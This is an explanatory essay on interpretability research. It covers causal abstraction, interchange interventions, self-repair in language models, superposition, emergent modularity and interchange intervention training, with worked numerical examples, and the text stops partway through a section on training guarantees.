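# Training neural networks to satisfy causal abstraction or modularity by construction

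## What must be true of a network for an intervention-based explanation of it to hold?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers tuned by an automatic procedure, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Its developers can read every one of these numbers and still not know how the network arrives at its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find out, often test an explanation by intervention. They change one internal part, leave the rest alone, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

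An *ordinary network* is trained only to do its task, and nothing in that training requires its parts to behave neatly under intervention. Some researchers have therefore tried to add *imposed structure*, which is internal organisation that a designer builds in deliberately. They train a network to match an algorithm written in advance, or to keep its parts separate from one another. Whether this helps depends on what an intervention-based explanation requires of a network, and much of the answer comes from a theory of causation that economists and philosophers developed for other purposes.

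### A network as a causal model

A feedforward network, the simplest kind, passes numbers in one direction through successive layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum to get its *activation*. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After training, the weights stay fixed and the activations vary with the input.

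Training usually begins with random weights. The *loss* is a formula that scores how wrong the outputs are. The *gradient* describes how the loss would change if each weight were changed slightly on its own. The training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that takes two positive numbers, x1 and x2, and returns the larger. Its three hidden units compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 + x2), and its output is half their sum. For inputs 3 and 5, the hidden activations are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5.

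A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a fixed function that computes the variable from certain other variables, called its parents. A network is a causal model in which every activation is a variable and the weighted sum followed by ReLU is its mechanism. An *intervention* overrides a mechanism. What Geiger and colleagues call a hard intervention holds a variable at a chosen value regardless of its parents, and everything downstream recomputes as usual. In the example, holding the second hidden unit at 0 lowers the output from 5 to 4. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with a different function, as editing a weight does.

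In a sense, we already have a complete causal account of every network, but nobody can read it. A useful explanation has to be another, much smaller causal model whose variables have names that people understand. The question is when this smaller model is true of the network.

### Swapping values between runs

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose someone proposes that the network adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal S, then adds the third. Checking the network's outputs cannot show whether this is right, because every order of addition gives the same total.

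An *interchange intervention* can. It runs the network on a *base* input while holding one internal part at the value that this part takes on a *source* input. Let the base be 1, 3, 5 and the source 4, 5, 6. In the small model S is 4 on the base and 9 on the source, so putting the 9 into the base run should give 9 + 5 = 14. Now do the same to the hidden unit that supposedly holds S. If the network outputs 14, that is a piece of evidence for the proposal, and if it outputs something else the proposal is wrong, at least about that unit. Borrowing the value from a real run has an advantage over picking a number out of the air, because the unit does take that value in normal operation. (The combination of the borrowed value with the rest of the base run may still be one that the network never produces by itself.)

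An *alignment* divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one to represent each variable of the small model and one for whatever the explanation ignores. For each variable of the small model, it also includes a map from the group's activations to the variable's values.

Write L for the network, H for the small model, and i for an intervention that fixes one or more whole groups. Let τ translate a full state of the network into a state of the small model, group by group, and let ω translate the intervention in the same way. Solve(L_i) is the state that the network ends up in under i. Then H is a *causal abstraction* of L, under that alignment, if for every i that has a translation

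τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the small model. This must hold for interventions on one variable or several at once, and the answers must match on all the named variables, not just the output.

This condition is demanding. The network that finds the larger of two numbers fails it under a two-step account, even though the account matches every output. In this account, the network checks whether the first number is the larger, then copies the larger one to the output. Suppose the yes-or-no variable is aligned with the first two hidden units, the base input is 3 and 5, and the source input is 9 and 2. The first number is larger in the source run, so after the swap the network should output the first base number, 3. Instead, the two units hold 7 and 0, the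 third still holds 8, and the output is 7.5. The two units carry the size of the difference as well as its sign, and the size affects the output. Geiger and colleagues offer the two-step account as an abstraction of this network, but by their own equation it is not one.

Since exact agreement is rare in practice, researchers report a score. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of matched interchange interventions after which network and small model give the same output:

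IIA = E over i drawn from P of 1[ out(τ(Solve(L_i))) = out(Solve(H_ω(i))) ].

Here P is the distribution from which the researcher draws interventions, "out" picks the output variable, and 1[…] equals 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. With agreement on 930 of 1,000 swaps, IIA is 93 per cent. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. When the source is a different input, the two scores can differ, and the Stanford AI Lab post reports that networks with perfect accuracy can have imperfect IIA.

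A high score is still a weaker condition than the equation, because it is an average over a sample and measures only outputs. It also depends on P, because a network that does not respond to a swap at all will pass if the swap would leave the small model's output unchanged.

Two units can jointly hold two named quantities along tilted axes, so that neither unit stands for anything on its own. In this case, Geiger and colleagues translate the activations into new coordinates (in their example, by undoing a 20-degree rotation), make the swap there, and translate back. A later section discusses how complicated the translation can be before the test stops meaning much.

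Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, write that there is no consensus about which of several closely related notions of abstraction suits which situation. They add a stronger one. The equation above compares what two models do under interventions, and their version also requires each mechanism of the small model to correspond to a definite piece of the large one. That seems closer to what people mean when they say what a part of a network does, though Lorenz and Tull leave open how often the stronger relation holds in typical cases.

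### Autonomy, and whether real systems have it

All of this assumes that one can change a part and the rest will go on working as before. Economists call this property *autonomy* and have long been familiar with what happens without it.

The standard early treatment is *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* by the economist Trygve Haavelmo (1944). Haavelmo imagines testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests would yield a formula linking pressure on the throttle to top speed, accurate enough for driving. But the formula would not explain the car's inner workings, and it might fail as soon as anything in the car changed. Such a relation has very little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations hold. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have far more autonomy, because they describe some parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others.

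Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. Haavelmo considers all the structures that the economy might plausibly have, and a relation is more autonomous the larger the share of them in which it holds. A relation derived by combining several others, which he calls confluent, can never be more autonomous than the relations it combines. He took the term "autonomy" from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. A discussant in the proceedings *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* describes Frisch's idea as a feature that stays the same when other things change, and credits Tjalling Koopmans with a related sense, in which a relation is autonomous if one can take it out of one model and insert it in another.

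Most of the work on networks uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's formalism for interventions. According to Kawalec, Pearl credits Haavelmo with the central insight that the equations of an economic model represent hypothetical experiments, not statistical regularities, which is why they can be used to answer questions about the results of a policy.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward made autonomy a requirement on causal claims in general. They call it modularity, but that word has a different meaning in work on networks, so "autonomy" is the safer term. Woodward defines it by two conditions in *Invariance, Modularity, and All That*. Each equation in a system must hold under some range of interventions on its inputs. For each equation, it must also be possible to intervene on the variable it determines in a way that disrupts only that equation.

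A numerical example illustrates Woodward's argument for the requirement. Suppose Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y. Substituting for Y gives Z = 7X, so the pair "Y = 2X, Z = X + 3Y" and the pair "Y = 2X, Z = 7X" fit the same observations as long as nobody intervenes. Now suppose we set X to 1 and hold Y at 0. If Z = X + 3Y describes how Z is produced, Z is 1, whereas Z = 7X gives 7. The equation Z = 7X fails even though nobody intervened on Z, because it combines X's direct effect on Z with its effect through Y. Woodward holds that, among the systems of equations that fit the observations, we should prefer the one whose equations each still hold when an intervention breaks the others.

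He requires a causal claim to hold only under *some* range of interventions. Hooke's law is a true causal claim about gentle stretching of a spring, even though it fails if someone stretches the spring until it breaks. The same standard seems reasonable for a network, provided that whoever offers the explanation specifies the range.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks the modularity requirement comes from looking at the wrong machines. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, uses the example of a toaster, in which moving a lever moves the bread rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so no separate cause could move the rack alone. *Causation* uses a carburetor, where the flow of air, the pressure in the chamber and the release of petrol all follow causal laws that depend on the geometry of one chamber. Nobody can change one of these laws without redesigning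 the chamber and so changing the others. Cartwright contrasts this with Pearl's favourite illustration, a circuit board with a distinct physical mechanism behind each connection. She points out that such an arrangement wastes space and materials, and that good engineers make one piece of metal do several jobs.

Hausman argues that the complete cause of anything is complicated, so two effects will hardly ever share all their causes. For instance, the movement of the toaster's rack depends on its bolts, but the break in the circuit does not. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of the design that makes this a toaster, not another cause operating inside it. Woodward argues instead that the interventions need not be practicable, as long as there is a definite answer to what would happen if they were carried out. We can use Newtonian mechanics to work out what the tides would do if the moon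 were twice as far away, even if every physical way of moving the moon would also disturb the tides by some other route. The exchange went on for several years, and in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004) Hausman and Woodward conceded that Cartwright had exposed gaps in one of their arguments and set out to rebuild it.

Her case against autonomy as a universal mark of causation looks strong. But she never denied that some systems have autonomy, or that the interventionist's questions make sense for those systems, so the useful question is which systems have it.

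Every feedforward neural network, however tangled, is autonomous at the level of single weights, because each weight is an entry in a computer's memory and anyone can overwrite one entry without changing the others. In this respect the network is like Pearl's circuit board. Woodward's appeal to hypothetical interventions is unnecessary here, because real interventions on weights are easy and exact.

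The trivial autonomy of single weights is also of little use, because the explanations people can use name larger parts, such as the part that adds the first two numbers or the part that detects a negation. These parts may well relate to the weights as Cartwright's causal laws relate to the chamber. If two named functions run through the same weights, nobody can alter one and leave the other in working order. Other parts may also take over the work of one that a researcher has disabled (self-repair, discussed in the next section), and then the experiment no longer shows what the disabled part had been doing. So whether the parts named in an explanation are autonomous is an open question for each network and each explanation.

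### Right names and separate parts

Causal abstraction and modularity are separate goals that are easy to confuse. Causal abstraction requires that intervening on certain named variables has the right effects. Modularity, as the term is usually used for networks, requires only that the parts interact little. A network can have either without the other, as three invented networks that add positive numbers a, b and c show.

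One of them, the tangled adder, has a unit p = a + b and a unit q = c + 5p, and its output is q − 4p. On 1, 3, 5 this gives p = 4, q = 25 and an output of 9. The earlier explanation computes a subtotal S and then adds the third number. We align S with p and leave q in the group that the explanation ignores. If we swap in p = 9 from the run on 4, 5, 6, q becomes 50 and the output is 50 − 36 = 14, which matches the expected 9 + 5. This works for any numbers because q is recomputed from p, so q − 4p always equals c + p. The explanation is therefore an exact causal abstraction of this network, even though p strongly affects q and the total is correct only because the −4p in the output offsets most of the 5p in q. The further claim that q holds the third number is false, because swapping in q = 51 from the run on 4, 5, 6 gives 35, whereas the claim implies 4 + 6 = 10.

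The split adder computes u = b + c and v = a in two units with no connection between them, and outputs u + v. The designer's explanation is that the network adds a and b first. This is false despite the separation, because no part of the network holds a + b. The explanation predicts an output of 14 after a swap, but swapping u gives 12, and so does swapping v. A different explanation, in which the network adds b and c first, is true. Someone who had only separated the parts would still have to discover which explanation was true.

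The blended adder also has two unconnected units, u = 0.3a + 0.6b + 0.1c and v = 0.7a + 0.4b + 0.9c, and its output, u + v, is again the correct sum. Its wiring is as clean as the split adder's, but it is worse because holding either unit at zero distorts the contributions of all three numbers. In the split adder, holding v at zero only leaves out the first number.

Researchers describe this difference as one between structural and functional modularity. A network has *structural modularity* when connections are dense or strong within groups of units and sparse or weak between them. It has *functional modularity* when each group does a distinct job, which can be seen from what fails when that group is disabled. The blended adder has structural modularity but almost no functional modularity, so measuring the wiring alone would not distinguish it from the split adder.

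The two goals also ask different things of the designer. To train for causal abstraction one has to write down the small model beforehand, and so must already have an idea of how the task ought to be done. Training for modularity needs no such idea, which makes it easier to apply to tasks that nobody knows how to write an algorithm for, and leaves more to find out afterwards. In either case there are four places to apply the pressure:

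- the loss, by adding a penalty for wrong answers under interchange interventions, or for strong connections between groups;
- the weights, by fixing most of them at zero so that few connections remain to trace;
- the gradients, by letting certain training examples update only certain parts of the network;
- the architecture, by laying out the network so that its parts can exchange only limited information.

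## How modular are networks trained in the ordinary way?

Most tests of ordinary networks use *ablation*, which means disabling a component by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on another input. If the parts named in an explanation were autonomous, ablations would be easy to interpret, because the disabled part's function would be whatever the network could no longer do. But disabling a part that seemed important often changes a language model's behavior very little.

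Nearly all the evidence comes from *transformers*, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*, for how likely it is to come next. Each layer has *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and an *MLP*, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Each of these components adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later components read. The final total, rescaled to a standard size, determines the logits. Because the total is a sum, researchers can calculate a component's *direct effect*, how much its own output contributes to the logit of a given token.

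### A disabled part that is hardly missed

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, correctly continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components that produces it. Three "name-mover" heads in the circuit copy the right name to the output, and eight other heads serve as backups.

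In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of disabling the three name-movers. In the intact model, the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 2.57. Disabling the name-movers removes their direct effect, but the margin falls only to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that the name-movers account for about a tenth of the margin.

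Researchers call this *self-repair*, the tendency of other components to make up for an ablated one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the ablated head's direct effect).

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If nothing else in the network changed in response, ablating the head would lower that logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

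McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call this phenomenon the Hydra effect, in a paper of the same name. They gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and ablated one layer at a time. When they disabled the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed more to the model's preferred answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off units at random during training and so encourages spare capacity, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

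Rushing and Nanda later tested single heads on ordinary training text, in models from several families. They found self-repair in many later heads, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so that ablating a head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30 per cent of the self-repair came from the final rescaling step. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the running total, and the rescaling then magnifies what is left.

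### Looking for backups by removing what they back up

Self-repair makes an ablated component look unimportant because other components compensate for it, and it makes those backups look unimportant because they do little until the component is gone. Gong and colleagues prove that backups can be impossible to identify from the intact network alone. They construct a case in which a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated singly, so no score computed from those quantities could tell them apart.

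Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set S of components that the researcher already knows about. Let z_M be the logits when the components in M are disabled, and let E measure the size of a change in logits, weighted so that it reflects how far the output probabilities move. The score of a candidate u is

score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S and u}) − E(z_intact − z_u).

The researcher measures the effect of disabling u in the intact network, then in a network that has already lost S, and subtracts the first effect from the second. A backup scores high because it matters much more once S is gone. A component that matters equally in both cases scores zero, however important it is.

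With the three name-movers in the GPT-2 circuit as S, this method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best standard importance score computed on the intact network did so 67 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these trios instead of the name-movers lowered the method's figure to about 40 per cent, so its ranking depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much damage the removal does.

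The intact network is somewhat more informative than the 67 per cent suggests. Without removing any heads, Gong and colleagues reached 93 per cent by ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name-movers. However, disabling the heads picked by conditional co-ablation matched the effect of disabling the documented backups more closely than disabling the heads picked by this ranking. The labels also favour a removal method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by a similar removal experiment. Even so, only four of conditional co-ablation's top eight heads are among the documented eight. A further test, which does not rely on those labels, showed that the method's top eight heads were doing much of the repair. With the name-movers disabled, Gong and colleagues held these heads at the outputs they had in the intact run, which prevented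 them from responding. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and an average of 0.27 for eight random heads.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The score agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests on four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12.

### Repair, or a brake coming off

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair is not repair. In an invented example, a head adds 3 to the margin of the right answer, and a later component that opposes the head's signal subtracts 1, leaving a margin of 2. Disabling the head removes its 3 and leaves the later component with nothing to oppose, so that component subtracts 0 and the margin falls to 0. The drop is 2 where the direct effect predicted 3, so the formula above gives a self-repair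 of 1, although nothing has taken over the head's work. A backup component that was inactive until the head was disabled, and then added 1, would produce the same score.

A single ablation cannot separate these cases, but a graded one can. Ahmad and colleagues had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. Each statement had a twin with the opposite verdict. In every model, one or two "core" neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values along a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway to the twin's value and −1 is the twin's value. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict. A component that switches on in an emergency should sit still until the core's signal is lost and then rise. A standing opponent should follow a straight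 line,

contribution = own + γλ,

with a negative slope γ, because its opposition shrinks in proportion as the signal fades.

Of the 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call *counterweights*. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). The team also tested the GPT-2 name circuit. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes.

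*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that layers oppose each other even without ablation. In five of the seven model families studied, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote, on nearly every token. The correction is larger when the previous layer's output is stronger. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2, where researchers have studied self-repair most closely, so it cannot fully explain self-repair.

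The two accounts of the GPT-2 circuit are also more similar than they seem. If a backup's contribution rises steadily as the name-movers' signal fades, its slope is negative and it counts as a counterweight, but it still supplies part of the answer once the name-movers are gone. Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence that many components respond gradually and were active all along, but this doesn't show that nothing makes up for the loss. Their main experiment covers one task, measured at one token.

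Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, come closest to measuring how much each of the two effects contributes. They ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model. The rest of the network restored 0.97 of the lost logits. Of this, 0.32 came from reduced suppression by known suppressing heads, 0.51 from all other heads and MLPs, and the small remainder from rescaling. The 0.51 is a net figure and could include the effects of unidentified suppressing components, so genuine backup probably accounts for about half of the repair at most.

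Gupta and colleagues also found that repair weakens with size. In Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order, they compared ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct effect. The 410-million-parameter model recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while in the 12-billion-parameter model the output still lost about 0.38 logits. Backup heads were still at work in the largest model, however. When the researchers prevented selected backup heads from responding to a somewhat bigger ablation, the damage rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, so weaker repair doesn't necessarily make ablation more trustworthy in large models. The backup was also spread across more heads, with 34 needed to cover 90 per cent of the positive response, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. All these measurements used Mary-and-John prompts.

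### Why not just read the weights?

Experiments on a network are hard to interpret, and the main obstacle to tracing its connections directly instead is *superposition*. Networks seem to represent many more features (recognisable properties of the text, such as being in French) than they have dimensions, so the features have to overlap. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional space if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but writing 1 along one direction then also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two, even if the features are unrelated.

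The same crowding affects connections. Multiplying out the matrices between two features gives a *virtual weight*, the strength of the direct link between them through the residual stream. Some of these links are useful, but others, called *interference weights*, are by-products of the crowding and are either irrelevant or harmful.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found examples of interference weights in a one-layer transformer whose 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. In one example, the model must predict the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight running directly from "IN" to an output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

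To find out how common this is, they estimated the helpfulness of a sample of weights, defined as the average rise in loss when a weight is removed. They found helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude. Someone who looked only at the largest weights would therefore include links that do nothing useful and miss small ones that matter.

A better filter ranks weights by how much they change the model's output. Removing the bottom 70 per cent on this measure raised the loss by only about 0.01, from a little over 3, and the top weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Yet nearly half of the virtual weights had positive average helpfulness, which leaves tens of millions of connections to explain in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would make the connections sparser. Nobody has analysed a large model in this much detail, and the helpfulness measure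 takes so much computation that anyone is unlikely to do so soon.

### Modules that form without being asked for

Ordinary networks look much less entangled at a coarser scale than in the results described so far. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

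Each problem had a minimally different version with another answer, such as 86 + 16 for 86 + 15. For each MLP neuron, Han and colleagues multiplied the difference in its activation between the two versions by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer, to estimate how much swapping the neuron's value would change that preference. They kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average for two tasks in the same domain and by 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

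They then disabled one task's top neurons and measured accuracy on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
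| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The within-domain loss of 25.9 per cent depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally lowers it to about 19 per cent, still far above the cross-domain loss.

The main experiment replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative version of the problem, which removes information and also feeds in evidence for a wrong answer. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the neurons to their average values or to zero, so the pattern does not seem to depend on the kind of ablation.

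The earlier paper *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) also found neurons specialised by subject in a language model and an image model. But many of the same overlaps between subjects appeared when the selection method was applied to untrained copies with random weights, so some of the apparent organisation must have come from the data or the method. Han and colleagues instead checked their result by running their analysis on GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks and showed only a division between language and everything else. That counts against the idea that shared vocabulary within each domain explains their result, although GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models.

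I think this is good evidence of functional modularity at the level of broad domains. It is not evidence of structural modularity, since Han and colleagues did not measure the connections between the groups, and neurons for different domains are in the same layers. Other researchers have measured how cleanly the connections in ordinary networks divide into groups, as a later section describes. The modules are also loose, because even within a domain, most of one task's top neurons are missing from another task's list.

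### What it means to name one component

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether responsibility for an effect lies with the component that produces it in the intact network or with the components that compensate after that one is removed. GPT-2's name-movers help to write "Mary" to the output in a normal run, but the model would still prefer "Mary" without them. In a network without self-repair, a component would usually contribute to a behavior if and only if the behavior depended on it, and people easily infer one from the other.

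During self-repair, every backup head keeps the same weights and computes the same function as before the ablation, but from different inputs, so the network's mechanisms have not changed. A causal model that included the backup heads could predict the result correctly. The smaller explanation, which includes only three heads, fails to predict it, and this is a real failure by the standard of causal abstraction.

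Adding the backups to the explanation makes it longer, and removing the larger set may expose still more backups. With 34 heads sharing the response in a mid-sized model, the explanation loses the brevity that made it attractive.

For the same reason, a small drop after an ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. A large drop is better evidence that it matters, though Rushing and Nanda point out that later components can also malfunction when they receive unusual inputs. An ablation result means little unless the researcher states what value replaced the component's output and whether other components were free to respond.

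Claims about large groups of neurons are better supported. Han and colleagues can reasonably say that certain neurons matter for grammar and hardly at all for arithmetic, but their results don't similarly support the claim that a particular neuron holds the subtotal in a sum. Intervention-based explanations usually make claims of this second kind, and designers who impose structure want to make such claims true.

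## How does interchange intervention training work, and what does it guarantee?

An interchange intervention can show that an explanation of a finished network is false. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same interventions to train a network to fit the explanation. In this method, called *interchange intervention training* (IIT), the swaps take place during training, and the weights are updated to bring the network's output after a swap closer to the causal model's.

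This also removes a search problem. Testing a finished network requires guessing which part holds each variable, and the Stanford AI Lab post describes the number of possible guesses as astronomically large. With IIT, the designer chooses the parts beforehand and relies on training to put the variables there.

### The procedure

1. The designer writes a causal model H of the task, with at least one variable between input and output.
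2. The designer aligns each of these variables with a group of units in the network.
3. The training program draws two inputs, a base b and a source s, and picks a variable V.
4. It makes the interchange intervention on V in H. The result is the *counterfactual* output, what H would give for b if V had come from s, and it serves as the training target.
5. It makes the matching intervention in the network, on the group aligned with V.
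6. It scores the network's output against the target and shifts the weights to reduce the error.

In the earlier example of the three-number adder, the target would be 14. Summed over pairs of inputs, the loss for one variable is

IIT loss = Σ over b, s of ℓ( swap(H, b, s, V), swap(L_θ, b, s, Π_V) ).

Here L_θ is the network with weights θ, and Π_V is the group of units aligned with V. The expression swap(M, b, s, X) is the output of model M on b when X is set to its value on s. The function ℓ measures disagreement, for which Geiger and colleagues use *cross-entropy*, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer.

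Training adds this loss to the ordinary task loss. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used IIT to teach a language model which letters its tokens contain, and gave the two losses equal weight. Their training took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. The finished model needed no extra compute to run, because IIT adds no weights and the swaps happen only during training.

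The gradient takes an unusual route, because the network's output now depends on two runs. Suppose the swap replaces a group A within one layer and leaves the rest of the layer, B, alone. The output is then some function g of A's activations on the source and B's activations on the base:

output = g( h_A(s), h_B(b) ).

For a weight θ below the swap, the chain rule gives

d(output)/dθ = ∂g/∂h_A · dh_A(s)/dθ + ∂g/∂h_B · dh_B(b)/dθ.

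The first term propagates back through the source run and the second through the base run. A weight that influences both groups therefore receives a gradient contribution from each run. In an image network, for instance, the same filter scans every region of the picture, so one swap adjusts it for the source's version of the swapped region and the base's version of the others. Weights above the swap receive only one contribution. No gradient flows back through the value that A had on the base, because the swap discarded it.

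Going from testing to training requires only a small change in code. With the library *pyvene* (2024), a researcher makes the swap as usual and turns on gradients for the model's weights.

### One update to a network that computes AND

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each true (1) or false (0), and should output true only if both are true. Its first hidden unit has weights [0.45, 0.05] on the two inputs, and its second has weights [0.05, 0.5]. The network adds the two units' values, subtracts 1, and outputs true if the result is positive.

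| Input | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 |

All four answers are right. In the causal model, V1 copies the first input, V2 copies the second, and the output is true if both variables are true. The alignment pairs V1 with the first unit and V2 with the second. The four input combinations make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so there are 32 swaps to check, 16 for each variable.

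With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping V1 makes it true in the causal model. V2 is already true, so the output is true. In the network, the same swap changes the first unit to 0.45 while the second stays at 0.50, and 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, which counts as false.

Two other combinations, 0.50 + 0.50 and 0.45 + 0.55, also fail because each sums to 1, which makes the output 0 rather than positive. Each of the three failing combinations arises twice, once from swapping the first unit and once from exchanging base and source and swapping the second unit. So 6 of the 32 interventions fail, giving an IIA of 81.25 per cent.

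This score is less impressive than it sounds, because only 8 of the 32 swaps change the causal model's answer. A network whose output never changed in response to a swap would score 75 per cent. The AND network gets four of the eight answer-changing swaps right.

The failures come from the two small cross weights of 0.05, which feed each unit a little of the other input. The main weights add up to only 0.95. The cross weights raise the total to 1.05 on (true, true), but a swap can remove their contribution.

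The training program now makes one update on the failing swap, with "true" as the target. The updated weights that Geiger and colleagues report are consistent with a cross-entropy loss and a step size of 0.1. At an output of −0.05, the network gives "true" a probability of 0.4875, which is 0.5125 below the target of 1. Each weight therefore changes by about 0.051 (0.1 × 0.5125) times the rate at which the output rises with that weight.

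| Weight | Before | Rate | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first unit | 0.45 | 1 | 0.5012 |
| Second input to second unit | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5512 |
| Both cross weights | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| First unit to output | 1 | 0.45 | 1.0231 |
| Second unit to output | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0256 |
| Bias | −1 | 1 | −0.9488 |

The first unit's weights change according to the source run, and the second unit's according to the base run. In this network no weight feeds both units, so none receives both contributions.

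The same swap now gives 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488, which is about 0.13 and counts as true. The other two combinations that used to fail now give about 0.18. Among the swaps that should give false, the highest output is about −0.28. All 32 swaps succeed, the four ordinary answers are still right, and the causal model is now a causal abstraction of the network. The cross weights remain, so neither unit is a pure copy of its input, but the leakage no longer makes any swap fail.

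### What zero loss guarantees

If the IIT loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. The loss is a sum of ℓ terms, which are never negative, so a zero loss means every term is zero. Each term is zero only when the network's output, translated into an answer, equals the causal model's output. The two outputs therefore agree for every base and every source, which is what abstraction requires of a causal model with one intermediate variable.

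The converse fails in the AND network. The update reduced the loss on the swap it used only from 0.72 to 0.63, yet every answer is now right. Geiger and colleagues welcome this because they do not expect the loss to reach zero in practice. A cross-entropy loss cannot reach zero, because no finite output gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1.

Zero IIT loss guarantees matching effects under intervention, but training only reduces the loss and may not bring it to zero. Descriptions of IIT sometimes omit the zero-loss condition. For example, *CAuSE* (2025), which applies an IIT loss between two networks, presents matching effects as guaranteed by IIT.

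A low average loss still gives a weaker guarantee, which is a limit on how often swaps produce wrong answers. If the network gives a wrong answer after a swap, it gave the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy for that swap is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 over all pairs therefore limits failures to about 1.4 per cent of pairs.

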